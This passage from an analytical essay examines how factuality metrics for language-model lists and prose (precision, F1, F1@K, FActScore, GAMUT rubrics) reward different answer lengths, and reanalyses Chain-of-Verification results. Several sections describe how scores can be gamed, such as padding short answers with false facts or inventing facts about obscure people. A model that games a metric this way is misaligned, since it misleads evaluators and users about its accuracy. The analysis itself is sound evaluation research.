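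### What is known about lists?

The closest evidence on position in a list comes from *From Single to Multi* (2024), which had five models summarize several documents as bulleted lists and compared each bullet with a reference set of points. Later bullets were generally less accurate for all five models. However, accuracy rose over the first three bullets, because models often opened with broad introductory remarks that matched nothing in the reference set. Keeping only the first five bullets raised F1 by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points for the three models tested this way.

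A bullet could count as inaccurate here without being false, though. When the researchers read more than 700 bullets, most of the errors were uninformative or off the requested subject, and outright fabrications made up at most 9% of any model's errors. Later bullets were therefore less accurate mainly because they were less relevant. A change in the question can also reverse the usual relationship between length and accuracy. In the same experiment, models asked to include only points that several documents shared wrote shorter summaries, but their error rates rose by 10.5 percentage points for news and 4.2 for conversations.

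Comparisons between models provide little evidence about how one model's accuracy changes when it lists more items. In ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people grade lists from three models. Dividing the number of graded items by the number of questions gives the average list size.

| Model | Items per question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.0 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
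| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 34.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 7.0 | 15.5% | 19.1% |

Qwen gave the longest lists and had the lowest precision, but length alone doesn't explain this, because its recall was also about half that of the other models. If Qwen had learned as much as the others and only stopped later, its recall would be at least as high as theirs. The low recall means that it had learned fewer of the correct answers, or at least retrieved fewer, and filled its lists with wrong ones.

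ListQA's questions also differ in how many correct answers they have. Every model that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared on this point did better when the answer key had exactly three items than when it had more, usually by 1 to 3 points of F1. Scores were fairly stable for keys of four to eight items. This suggests that recalling a larger set isn't much harder for a model. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of requesting more items, because the instructions were the same for every question and more answers counted as correct when the key was longer.

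The evidence from reference lists is similarly unclear. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) sent ten models the same requests for scholarly references and checked the results against three databases. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave by far the fewest references, 3,555 and 3,293, and had the lowest fabrication rates, 11.4% and 23.3%. The other eight models each gave between about 6,800 and 9,000. Among those eight, models that gave more references tended to have somewhat lower fabrication rates (a correlation of about −0.5, which is weak evidence with so few models). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest fabrication rate, 56.8%, and one of the smaller totals in that group.

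Even the advantage of the two models that gave short lists depends partly on the matching rule. Naser also tried a looser rule that accepted references that resembled a real paper but had some details wrong. Under that rule, GPT-5-nano's fabrication rate was 17.8% and Llama 4 Maverick's was 11.8%, even though Maverick gave about two and a half times as many references.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy doesn't decline as answers get longer. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that each chatbot's rate of made-up citations stayed roughly constant when researchers repeated their requests. Most of the tools that invented citations did so from the first response. The result covers only short conversations, and repeating a request differs somewhat from asking for a longer list because the model can repeat articles.

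The clearest sign of falling marginal accuracy in lists comes from a system that ranks its items. *Recall Them All* (2024) used language models to extract long lists of names from whole books, such as all the chief executives of a company. The models often listed far too many names. Without retrieved passages, 55.3% of the names they generated didn't appear in the book. The system then scored the candidates. In one configuration, it recovered 44.4% of the chief executives in the answer key at 80% precision and 64.7% at 50% precision.

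Those two points give a rough estimate of the accuracy of the added names. For a key of 100 names, the stricter list has 44.4 correct names out of 55.5, and the looser one has 64.7 out of 129.4. The looser list therefore adds 73.9 names, of which 20.3, or 27%, are correct. This treats the reported averages as if they came from one list. Accuracy falls much more steeply here than in GPT-4o's biographies, but the system sorted these names by its own score after generating them. A model writing a list in one go orders its answers less reliably, as Lee and colleagues found with Llama 2, so its accuracy would probably fall less steeply.

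None of these studies includes the most direct test, which would be to give one model the same list question and ask for 5, 10 or 50 items. The claim that asking for longer lists makes them less accurate is therefore mostly inferred from studies of prose answers. The controlled evidence for prose comes from a single model released in 2024. The ListQA, HalluHard and citation tests include models from 2025 and 2026 but don't vary the requested length.

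The size of the effect in prose is also a poor guide to its size in lists. A biography can nearly always include another true detail, but a list question may have only a few correct answers. In the ListQA example, four films won the Silwerskerm Award, so a model that listed 10 films as requested could reach a precision of at most 40%, and one that listed 50 could reach at most 8%. With an answer key of 600 politicians, a request for 50 names would impose no such limit, and any decline in precision would depend on how many of the politicians the model could name. An experiment on requested list size would therefore need to vary the size of the answer key too, and to record whether the model gives fewer answers than requested when it has no more good ones.

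## What list length does each score reward?

Suppose that Method A's developer knows how likely each of its 12 candidates is to be correct and wants the highest possible benchmark score. The best place to stop the list depends on the score. It is after 1 item for precision, 8 for F1 and 12 for recall, with the same candidates every time. (Training a model on a score can move its stopping point in the same way.)

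We can find the best stopping point by comparing the expected score with and without the next item. This gives an *inclusion rule*, which is the chance of being correct above which adding an item raises the expected score. As before, $p$ is the next item's chance of being correct, and $m$ is the number of items in the answer key. The list so far has $n$ items, of which $c$ are correct on average. The rules assume that the chances are accurate, so that 70% of the candidates with a chance of 0.70 are correct.

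### Precision and recall

As shown earlier, an item raises precision only if its chance of being correct, $p$, is above the list's current precision, $c/n$. None of Method A's items after the first meets this condition, so precision is highest when the list contains only the first item, which has a 0.95 chance of being correct.

When a score leaves out refusals, as FActScore does, a model can also raise its score by declining questions it would answer less accurately. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure, so declining to write about obscure people would have raised its average.

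Any item with a chance of being correct raises expected recall, so the best list for recall includes all 12 candidates. If Method A had more names to guess, the best list would be even longer. For example, a list of every film ever made would have perfect recall on any question that asks for films.

### F1

F1 is $2c/(n+m)$, so one more item raises it if

$$\frac{2(c+p)}{n+m+1} > \frac{2c}{n+m}$$

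Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

$$p > \frac{c}{n+m} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding an item therefore raises F1 if the item's chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. After seven items, Method A's F1 is 0.624, so the eighth item needs a chance above 0.312. Its chance is 0.40, and adding it raises F1 to 0.633. The ninth item needs a chance above 0.317 but has only 0.30, so the best list has 8 items.

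The eighth item is more likely to be wrong than right, but leaving it out would lower the expected score. F1 is never above 1, so the cutoff is never above 0.5, and adding an item that is more likely right than wrong always raises the expected score. An empty list has an F1 of 0, so adding a first item raises the expected score even if that item is very doubtful.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the general result for programs that sort cases into "yes" and "no". Putting a candidate on a list amounts to saying yes to it. Their proof holds every other decision fixed and compares F1 with one small group of cases marked yes and then no. Marking the group yes is better if the odds that a case in it is correct are at least

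$$\frac{\text{correct items given}}{\text{correct items given} + \text{wrong items given} + \text{correct items missed}}$$

where the counts come from the best possible set of decisions. For Method A's eight-item list, this ratio is 5.7/(5.7 + 2.3 + 4.3), or 0.46. Odds of 0.46 to 1 are the same as a chance of 0.317, which is half of the best F1.

An odd consequence of the theorem is that whether an item belongs on the list depends on the other candidates. In one of Lipton and colleagues' examples, a candidate with a 0.1 chance of being correct should be included if it is the most likely one. If there are many others with a 0.5 chance each, the best F1 is close to 2/3, and the same candidate should be left out because it would need a chance above 1/3.

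They also show that a program that can't distinguish correct cases from incorrect ones maximizes its expected F1 by marking every case correct. Suppose a model has 100 candidates, five of which are correct, and can't tell them apart. Listing ten at random gives an expected F1 of 0.07, while listing all 100 gives 0.10, even though 95 of those items are wrong.

The list length a score rewards also depends on how the benchmark averages across questions. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, the one in the example and a harder one. The harder question also has ten answers in its key, but Method A has only ten weak candidates for it, each with a 0.15 chance of being correct.

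| | Best list, easier question | Best list, harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each question's F1 | 8 items | 10 items |
| F1 from pooled items | 10 items | 0 items |

If the benchmark averages the two F1 scores, each question has its own cutoff. Even the full list of ten on the harder question has an F1 of only 0.15, so the cutoff there is 0.075 and every weak guess raises the score. If the benchmark pools the items instead, both questions share a cutoff of about 0.21. The weak guesses are now below the cutoff, while the ninth and tenth items on the easier question are above it.

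Averaging F1 therefore encourages the most guessing where a model has the least information. Lipton and colleagues found the same problem in assigning 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. If a program has lost the information to recognize a rare label, it does best on F1 averaged over labels by assigning that label frequently.

In practice, nobody answering a list question knows the size of the answer key for certain. Lipton and colleagues describe a procedure for this case that picks the most useful items for each possible list size, averages F1 over the possible key sizes, and keeps the list size with the highest average.

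Stopping at exactly 8 items also makes little difference for Method A, whose F1 is between 0.61 and 0.63 at every length from 7 to 11. Stopping at 4 would lower its F1 by 0.13, but listing all 12 would lower it by only 0.03, so a developer who was unsure where to stop would do better to list too many items than too few.

### Exact match and fixed penalties

Some benchmarks give credit only if a list contains every correct answer and nothing else. El Hamdani and colleagues criticized this kind of strict grading. To apply this score to Method A, we must assume that its 12 candidates include every correct answer, because otherwise every list would fail.

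If the candidates are independent, meaning that learning whether one is correct reveals nothing about the others, the chance of an exact match is the product of each listed candidate's chance of being correct, $p$, and each omitted candidate's chance of being wrong, $1-p$. Adding a candidate to the list replaces its $1-p$ with $p$, which raises the product if $p$ is above 0.5.

Method A should therefore give 6 items. Adding the seventh makes no difference, because its chance of being correct is exactly 0.50. Even with 6 items, the chance of a perfect answer is only 2.6%, compared with 0.7% for 4 items and about 0.01% for all 12.

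The rule can fail when candidates depend on each other. Suppose the complete answer has a 40% chance of being X alone, a 30% chance of being Y and Z, and a 30% chance of being W and Z. Z has a 60% chance of being correct, but the best guess at the complete answer is still X alone.

Another option is to give one point for each correct item and take away $L$ points for each wrong one. Adding an item then changes the expected total by $p - L(1-p)$, which is positive if

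$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty for a wrong item, $L$ | Chance needed | Items Method A should give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | above 0.33 | 8 |
| 1 | above 0.50 | 6 (a seventh makes no difference) |
| 2 | above 0.67 | 5 |
| 3 | above 0.75 | 4 |
| 9 | above 0.90 | 1 (a second makes no difference) |

The evaluator sets this cutoff by choosing $L$ according to how much harm a wrong item does. Someone looking for films to watch might accept a low $L$, while a lawyer who needs court opinions to cite might want a high one. Unlike the cutoff for F1, this cutoff doesn't depend on the other candidates or the size of the key.

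*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of about 4,300 questions with single short answers, proposes this score as one without a loophole. It also describes an F-score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempts. If the model attempts $a$ of $N$ questions and gets $c$ right, the F-score is $2c/(a+N)$. This has the same form as F1 for lists, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 0.40 would gain from any guess with more than a 0.20 chance of being right.

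Maximizing F1 has the same effect as penalizing errors by an amount $L$ that depends on the system's performance. For Method A, the cutoff of 0.317 corresponds to an $L$ of 0.46. $L$ is close to 1 for a nearly perfect system and close to 0 for a very weak one.

An evaluator who uses a fixed penalty needs to be careful about averages. Dividing each question's total by the size of its key leaves the cutoff unchanged. Dividing by the size of the generated list gives

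$$\frac{c - L(n-c)}{n} = (1+L)\frac{c}{n} - L$$

which depends only on precision. The best list would again have a single item, whatever the value of $L$.

### Scores with a target

Full recall is a strange goal when the answer key has hundreds of items and a reader wants only a few, so Gao and colleagues introduced recall-5. This score is the number of correct items divided by five, capped at 1.

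Method A's expected number of correct items reaches five at its seventh item. Each item up to that point raises recall-5. Later items still help slightly, because there is about a 22% chance that fewer than five of the first seven are correct. Recall-5 doesn't penalize extra items, which is why Gao and colleagues report precision next to it.

The cap also has little effect on a model that rarely finds five correct answers. When ChatGPT answered the QAMPARI questions from memory, its lists averaged 17 items and its recall-5 was 32.9%. It therefore averaged only about 1.6 correct items per question, counting at most five. For most such lists, recall-5 rewards adding items just as ordinary recall does.

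A target can also provide a form of recall for prose, where no answer key exists. Wei and colleagues introduced F1@K for this purpose in 2024, and Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted it for their own factuality score. Let $S$ be the number of supported facts in an answer, $n$ the total number of facts and $K$ the target. Precision is $S/n$, and recall is $S/K$ up to a maximum of 1. Their harmonic mean is

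$$F_1@K = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2S}{n+K} & \text{if } S \le K \\[2ex] \dfrac{2S}{n+S} & \text{if } S > K \end{cases}$$

Below the target, this is ordinary F1 with $K$ in place of the key size. Adding a fact raises the expected score if its chance of being correct is more than half the current score. Above the target, recall stays at 1 and only precision can change, so adding a fact raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is higher than the current precision.

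The table treats Method A's 12 candidates as facts that the method could include in a prose answer, and again treats expected counts as actual counts.

| Facts given | Expected correct | F1@5 | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.50 | 0.778 | 0.500 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 4.20 | 0.840 | 0.560 | 0.336 |
| 6 | 4.80 | **0.873** | 0.600 | 0.369 |
| 7 | 5.30 | 0.862 | 0.624 | 0.393 |
| 8 | 5.70 | 0.832 | **0.633** | 0.407 |
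| 9 | 6.00 | 0.800 | 0.632 | 0.414 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 0.769 | 0.625 | **0.417** |
| 11 | 6.45 | 0.739 | 0.614 | 0.416 |
| 12 | 6.60 | 0.710 | 0.600 | 0.413 |

With a target of 5, the best answer has 6 facts, and with a target of 20, it has 10. The seventh fact shows how the cap works when $K$ is 5. Its 0.50 chance is more than half the current score of 0.873, so it would pay if the target were far off. But the answer already has 4.8 correct facts on average, and only the next 0.2 of a fact can raise recall. (Allowing for chance in the number of correct facts lowers the scores a little, but 6 facts is still best.)

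### Who sets the target?

The choice of $K$ can matter as much as the quality of the answers. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by language models, reports that Wei and colleagues measured GPT-4 Turbo's F1@K at 95.0% with a target of 64 facts and 66.4% with a target of 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5%, mostly because its answers were short. These scores imply a recall of about 61%, or roughly 39 supported facts per answer.

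Song and colleagues gave the 16 models they were testing 50 prompts from each of several sources. They counted the claims in each answer that a reader could check, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction, and set $K$ for each source to the median count across all the models' answers. $K$ ranged from 11 for prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts about objects and concepts, and was 26 for biographies.

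This median includes unsupported claims, but only supported ones count towards the target. At least half of the answers have $K$ or fewer claims, so they can reach full recall only if they have exactly $K$ claims, all supported. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also uses VeriScore but describes $K$ as the median number of supported claims. That target is lower, and about half of the answers reach it. F1@K scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same text.

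Taking $K$ from the competitors' answers also makes each model's score depend on how much the other models write. Suppose a concise answer has 20 claims, 18 of them supported, and a longer one has 40 claims, 28 of them supported.

| | Precision | F1@20 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Longer answer | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The concise answer scores higher with a target of 20, and the longer one scores higher with a target of 32. Adding wordy models to the comparison could raise the median from 20 to 32 and reverse the ranking, even if neither answer changed.

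Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and penalizes short, direct answers when other models write more than the question needs. In a likely example, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 43.5% on VeriScore, compared with 56.0% for the June version. They attribute the drop to shorter answers, which averaged 8.6 sentences in the newer version and 16.0 in the older one.

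Using a single target for a whole group of prompts creates another problem, because less is known about some subjects. Suppose only ten facts about an obscure person are on record. A biography that gives all ten without a mistake has an F1@26 of 20/36, or 0.56. Adding a guess then raises the expected score if the guess has more than a 0.28 chance of being correct, so the score encourages a model to invent facts about obscure people once it has run out of real ones.

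### FActScore's penalty for short answers

On its own, FActScore's precision would favour a biography with one safe fact. The code that Min (2023) released for computing the score adds a penalty for very short answers. If a biography has $n$ facts and $n$ is 10 or less, the code multiplies its precision by

$$e^{\,1-10/n}$$

The multiplier is 1 (no penalty) at ten or more facts, 0.78 at eight, 0.37 at five and less than 0.001 at one. The threshold of ten facts, or about two sentences, is the default value of a setting called gamma, which users can set to 0 to turn off the penalty.

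For Method A's candidates, the penalty raises the highest-scoring list length from 1 fact to 10. The penalized score is 0.55 at 8 facts, 0.60 at 9, 0.63 at 10 and 0.59 at 11.

Below ten facts, the penalty is steep enough that adding even a false fact can raise the score. Adding a false tenth fact multiplies precision by 0.9 but removes a penalty factor of 0.895, so the score rises by about 0.6%. The gain is larger for shorter answers. A developer could exploit this by padding every short answer to ten facts, true or not.

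The effect on published rankings is probably small. According to the code's documentation, the penalty usually leaves the order of systems unchanged unless some always write very short answers. Among the 12 models whose results come with the code, the one with the shortest biographies averages 16.6 facts per biography.

For answers of that length, FActScore depends on precision alone. Alpaca 13B, which wrote those 16.6-fact biographies, has a FActScore of 47.7%, and Vicuna 13B has 46.6% with 50.9 facts. The scores are almost equal, but Vicuna's biographies had about 24 supported facts each and Alpaca's about 8. With a target of 26, F1@K would be roughly 0.62 for Vicuna and 0.37 for Alpaca. (This uses average counts, covers only the biographies that each model agreed to write, and borrows a target from VeriScore, which splits text differently.)

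### Charging more for a contradiction than an omission

The scores discussed so far count errors among the facts a model gives. A *rubric* instead lists what a good answer should contain, and a grader checks the answer against each requirement. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for GAMUT, a Meta benchmark of 1,813 questions that someone might ask while wearing smart glasses, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. Each rubric has about 15 checks.

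For each check, a language model decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If $M$, $P$, $O$ and $C$ are the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + O + 2C}$$

An omission adds 1 to the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged, while a contradiction subtracts 2 from the numerator and adds 2 to the denominator. Chen and colleagues compute this score separately for three levels of importance, then average the three scores with weights of 0.6 for essential content, 0.3 for valuable content and 0.1 for background.

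To see when an uncertain statement pays, take a level with ten checks, of which the answer meets five and misses five. Its score is 0.50. If the model attempts a sixth check and gets it right, the score rises to 0.60. If it contradicts the check instead, the score falls to 3/11, or 0.27. The possible loss is 2.3 times the possible gain, so the attempt needs a chance above 0.69. In general, where $B$ is the bottom of the fraction before the attempt, it pays if

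$$\frac{p}{1-p} > (2+s)\,\frac{B}{B+1}$$

For a level with many checks, the required chance rises from about 0.67 when $s$ is 0 to about 0.75 when $s$ is close to 1. This resembles a fixed penalty of 2 to 3 points per error. The requirement is much stricter than F1's and becomes stricter as an answer improves.

GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Qwen3-VL 235B, 34.2% to 33.0%, even though it met 29.7% of the checks and Qwen met 39.4%. Qwen contradicted more of the checks, 8.7% to GPT-4o's 3.4%, and the score penalizes contradictions more than omissions. Without that extra penalty, Qwen would lead by about 45% to 36%, on a rough count that ignores the levels of importance.

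However, the formula applies this penalty only when an answer contradicts something in the rubric. Many questions, such as which dishes use a certain ingredient, have more acceptable answers than anyone would want to read. GAMUT handles these with what Chen and colleagues call a flexible list, which appears in 86% of the questions. For a pool of seven dishes, one check might require at least two of them, and seven less important checks would each give credit for one dish.

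Chen and colleagues write that naming a dish outside the seven "neither helps nor hurts". That seems fair when the dish is valid and the rubric's makers overlooked it. But the formula has no term for false statements outside the rubric, so the same rule covers a dish that doesn't contain the ingredient. An answer with all seven dishes and ten invented ones would get the same score as one with the seven alone, unless the grading model marked an invented dish as contradicting one of the checks.

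GAMUT can therefore favour very different list lengths. Suppose Method A's question becomes a rubric with ten checks, one for each item in the key. If wrong items match nothing in the rubric, they don't lower the score, and the highest-scoring list has all 12 candidates. If every wrong item contradicts a check, the highest-scoring list has 5.

One remedy is to check the rest of the answer as well. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, extends its rubric whenever a fact-check confirms an error that the rubric didn't already cover. The deduction is 3 points for a minor error, 12 for a major one, and 25 for a critical one, such as an error that reverses the main conclusion. Several false claims with the same cause incur one penalty, so the total deduction doesn't always grow with the number of false claims.

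### The rules side by side

The favoured lengths below apply to Method A's 12 candidates and a ten-item key, with expected counts treated as actual counts. For exact match, the candidates are assumed to include every item in the key.

| Score | An item pays if its chance of being correct is | Favoured length | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | above current precision | 1 | Giving only the surest item |
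| Recall | above 0 | 12 | Listing every candidate |
| F1 | above half the current F1 | 8 | Including some items that are probably wrong, especially on hard questions |
| Exact match | above 0.5 | 6 or 7 | Including whatever is more likely right than wrong |
| One point per correct item, minus $L$ per wrong one | above $L/(1+L)$ | 8 if $L$ is 0.5, 4 if $L$ is 3 | Using the same cutoff on every question |
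| Recall-5 | above 0, until five items are correct | 7 or more | Listing until five items are probably correct, with no reason to stop there |
| F1@K | above half the current score until $K$ facts are correct, then above current precision | 6 if $K$ is 5, 10 if $K$ is 20 | Writing more when the target is higher |
| FActScore with the short-answer penalty | anything up to ten facts, then above current precision | 10 | Padding short answers to ten facts |
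| GAMUT, if wrong items match nothing in the rubric | above 0 | 12 | Adding extras freely |
| GAMUT, if every wrong item contradicts a check | above roughly 0.67 to 0.75 | 5 | Leaving out doubtful statements |

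## How can list size make one answering method look more correct than another?

Each score favours a different list length, so a method that makes a model list fewer items can raise precision without making the model any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To check whether a method did more than shorten the list, we need to know how many correct and wrong items each method gave. A few papers report these counts, or enough data to calculate them, and the counts often change how we interpret a paper's main result.

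### Checking a list before giving it

Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) in 2023 as a way for a model to correct its own answers. It has four steps.

1. The model drafts an answer. In their example, a draft list of politicians born in New York starts with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. The model writes questions that test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
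3. The model answers those questions. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. The model writes a final answer that takes the checks into account. The new list starts with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The same model does all of this from memory, without a search engine. The versions of the method differ in what the model can see while it answers its questions. In the *joint* version, it writes the questions and answers together and can see the draft. In the *two-step* version, it answers the questions without seeing the draft, because models tend to repeat mistakes they can see. In the *factored* version, it answers each question separately, also without seeing the draft.

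Most of the tests used Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023. The baseline was the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B Chat, with a plain prompt and with an instruction to think step by step. The results below are for the Wikidata questions, which ask for people in a given profession who were born in a given city.

| Method | Correct items | Wrong items | List size | Precision |
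|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, plain prompt | 0.55 | 3.93 | 4.48 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 Chat, step by step | 0.75 | 8.92 | 9.67 | 0.08 |
| Llama 65B, baseline | 0.59 | 2.95 | 3.54 | 0.17 |
| Llama 65B, CoVe joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| Llama 65B, CoVe two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama 65B, CoVe factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 1.17 | 0.32 |

The two-step version more than doubled the baseline's precision, from 0.17 to 0.36. It also shortened the average list by 70%, from 3.5 items to 1.1. Wrong items fell by 77% and correct items by 36%. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct items relatively small. It is small compared with the fall in errors, but a user who wanted names would get about a third fewer correct ones.

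Ranking the six rows by correct items almost reverses the ranking by precision. The step-by-step prompt has the lowest precision, and Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting doesn't help. Yet it produced the most correct names of any method, 0.75 per question. It listed 5.2 more items than the plain prompt, of which only 0.2, or about 4%, were correct. Few users would want those extra items, but the low precision doesn't show that step-by-step prompting made the model worse at recalling correct names.

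F1 would also rank CoVe below the baseline. Against an answer key of 600 people, the baseline's F1 is roughly 0.20% and the two-step version's is 0.13%. This isn't a good reason to prefer the baseline, because when the key is this much longer than the lists, $n + m$ hardly changes with list size. F1 then depends almost entirely on the number of correct items and barely penalizes errors.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong name gives a more useful comparison. If a right name earns 1 point and a wrong name loses $L$, the baseline scores $0.59 - 2.95L$ per question and the two-step version of CoVe scores $0.38 - 0.68L$. CoVe scores higher when $L$ is above about 0.09, so it is the better choice for anyone who wouldn't accept 11 more wrong names to get one more right one. With a penalty of 1, the scores are −2.36 and −0.30, both lower than the 0 that an empty list would score.

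### Did CoVe do more than shorten the lists?

If CoVe had deleted items at random, precision would have stayed at 0.17, and the two-step lists, which averaged 1.06 items, would have had about 0.18 correct items each. They had 0.38, more than twice as many, so the deletions were far from random. CoVe removed a net 2.48 items per question, only 8.5% of them correct.

A tougher comparison for CoVe would be a baseline model that stops sooner. If the baseline's first item was correct 36% of the time, keeping only that item would have matched CoVe without any checking. The later items would then have to be correct only 8.5% of the time, a very steep decline. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 put its more likely answers first only somewhat more often than chance, so stopping sooner would probably achieve some of CoVe's gain but not all of it.

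The published averages are not enough to settle this. Settling it would take a *matched-size comparison*, in which both methods give the same number of items. Here, that would mean cutting each baseline list to the length of the CoVe list for the same question, then counting the correct items in each.

There is some indirect evidence that the checks contributed real information. When the model answered its verification questions one at a time, it got about 70% of them right, though only 17% of the people in its draft lists belonged there. The first percentage is about facts such as birthplaces and the second is about list membership, but together they suggest that the model often had the information to reject a name it had just given.

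An ordinary filter with 70% accuracy could account for both the gain in precision and the loss of correct names. Suppose each check reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, whether the item is right or wrong, and the model drops every item that fails. It would keep $0.59 \times 0.7 = 0.41$ correct items and $2.95 \times 0.3 = 0.89$ wrong ones, for a precision of 0.32. The factored version, which checks each item separately, kept 0.38 correct items and 0.79 wrong ones, also for a precision of 0.32. The match is partly luck, since a model can name the wrong birthplace and still correctly reject someone.

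CoVe's results look better on a harder set of lists, drawn from Wikipedia categories such as endemic orchids of Vietnam. The factored version gave 0.52 correct items per question, against 0.55 for the baseline, while wrong items fell from 4.05 to 1.52. The baseline could match that by stopping sooner only if nearly all of its correct answers were at the top of its lists.

However, some of these counts must contain an error. For the two-step version, the paper reports 0.50 correct items, 0.52 wrong ones and a precision of 0.21, but those counts give a precision of 0.49. The factored version's counts give 0.25, compared with the reported 0.22. If the factored version's precision and correct-item count are right, its lists averaged about 2.4 items, roughly half as many as the baseline's, and it still lost very few correct answers.

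The wording of the checks also affected precision on these lists, which in the factored version was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no questions did worse because ChatGPT, in a few examples, tended to agree with the statement in the question whether or not it was true. A checker that agrees too readily would also leave more items on the list. The paper reports only precision for this comparison, so we can't tell how many correct items each kind of question removed.

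MultiSpanQA provides better evidence that CoVe improves answers. This benchmark contains questions with several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year, and the test used 418 of these questions. CoVe raised precision, recall and F1.

| Method on MultiSpanQA | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall ÷ precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
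| CoVe joint | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| CoVe factored | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

The factored version of CoVe scores 8 points higher than the baseline on recall and 10 points higher on precision. Deleting items can't raise recall, so CoVe must have added some correct answers that the baseline lists lacked. The last column, which estimates list size relative to the answer key, is nearly the same for both methods, so this is close to a comparison of equal-sized lists, though only on average.

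The gain may not carry over to long lists. When a model checks the year the printing press was invented, the check can supply the right year to replace a wrong one. A model that learns Hillary Clinton came from Chicago can remove her from a list of New Yorkers, but that fact doesn't give it another New Yorker to add.

### Higher scores for shorter biographies

Dhuliawala and colleagues also used CoVe to write the biographies from the FActScore tests. They added a fourth version, *factor+revise*, in which the model explicitly compares each check with the draft before rewriting the draft. The score rose from 55.9% for the baseline to 71.4%, while the average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. With this version, a 2023 model with no search engine scored higher than Perplexity AI, which had one.

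Multiplying each score by the number of facts gives a rough count of supported facts. The last column shows F1@K with a target of 26 facts, the number that VeriScore used for biographies. These figures are calculated from averages, so only large differences mean much.

| System | FActScore | Facts | Supported | Unsupported | F1@26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B, CoVe factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 0.46 |
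| Llama 65B, CoVe factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 0.40 |
| Perplexity AI | 61.6% | 40.8 | 25.1 | 15.7 | 0.75 |
| ChatGPT | 58.7% | 34.7 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 0.67 |
| Llama 65B, baseline | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, plain prompt | 41.3% | 64.9 | 26.8 | 38.1 | 0.58 |

This is a good result for CoVe against its own baseline. Factor+revise cut unsupported facts by about half and supported ones by only 5%. Cutting the last 4.3 facts from the average baseline biography would do the same only if those facts were about 12% accurate, compared with 56% for the whole biography. Zhao and colleagues found no drop in accuracy nearly that steep in GPT-4o's biographies, although GPT-4o is a much stronger model.

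Length also can't explain the gain from factored to factor+revise, because the score rose by nearly 8 points while the biographies became slightly longer. Supported facts went up and unsupported facts went down, as expected from better checking.

Perplexity AI's biographies had nearly three times as many supported facts as CoVe's, but more than four times as many unsupported ones. With a target of 26 facts, Perplexity leads CoVe by 0.75 to 0.46, and CoVe's advantage over its own baseline shrinks to about 0.02. A target that high penalizes short biographies, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the worked examples in the prompt largely determined the length of Llama 65B's answers. CoVe's 10-point lead in FActScore therefore shows that its sentences were more reliable on average, but not that it could write a biography as informative as Perplexity's with fewer mistakes. Perplexity also did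 better on the rarest facts, where searching helps most.

Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that FActScore is comparable across models whose answers differ in length because it divides by the number of facts. To check, they cut Llama 2 70B Chat's biographies, the longest in the comparison, to ten sentences. The score rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%.

This check is sensible, and it makes length an unlikely explanation for a gap of 15 or 20 points, but it tests the wrong range of lengths. If Llama 2's sentences held about 4.4 facts each, as ChatGPT's did in the FActScore tests, the biographies cut to ten sentences still had around 44 facts, while CoVe's had 12. In GPT-4o's biographies, almost all of the fall in marginal accuracy came near the beginning, after the first 100 words. A cut at ten sentences would miss most of such a fall. Cutting the biographies to 12 facts would have been a closer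 test.

### Counting claims against reference facts

CoVe's advantage on list questions came with shorter answers. Writing long answers can also make a model look better or worse than its rivals, depending on whether a benchmark reports precision or recall.

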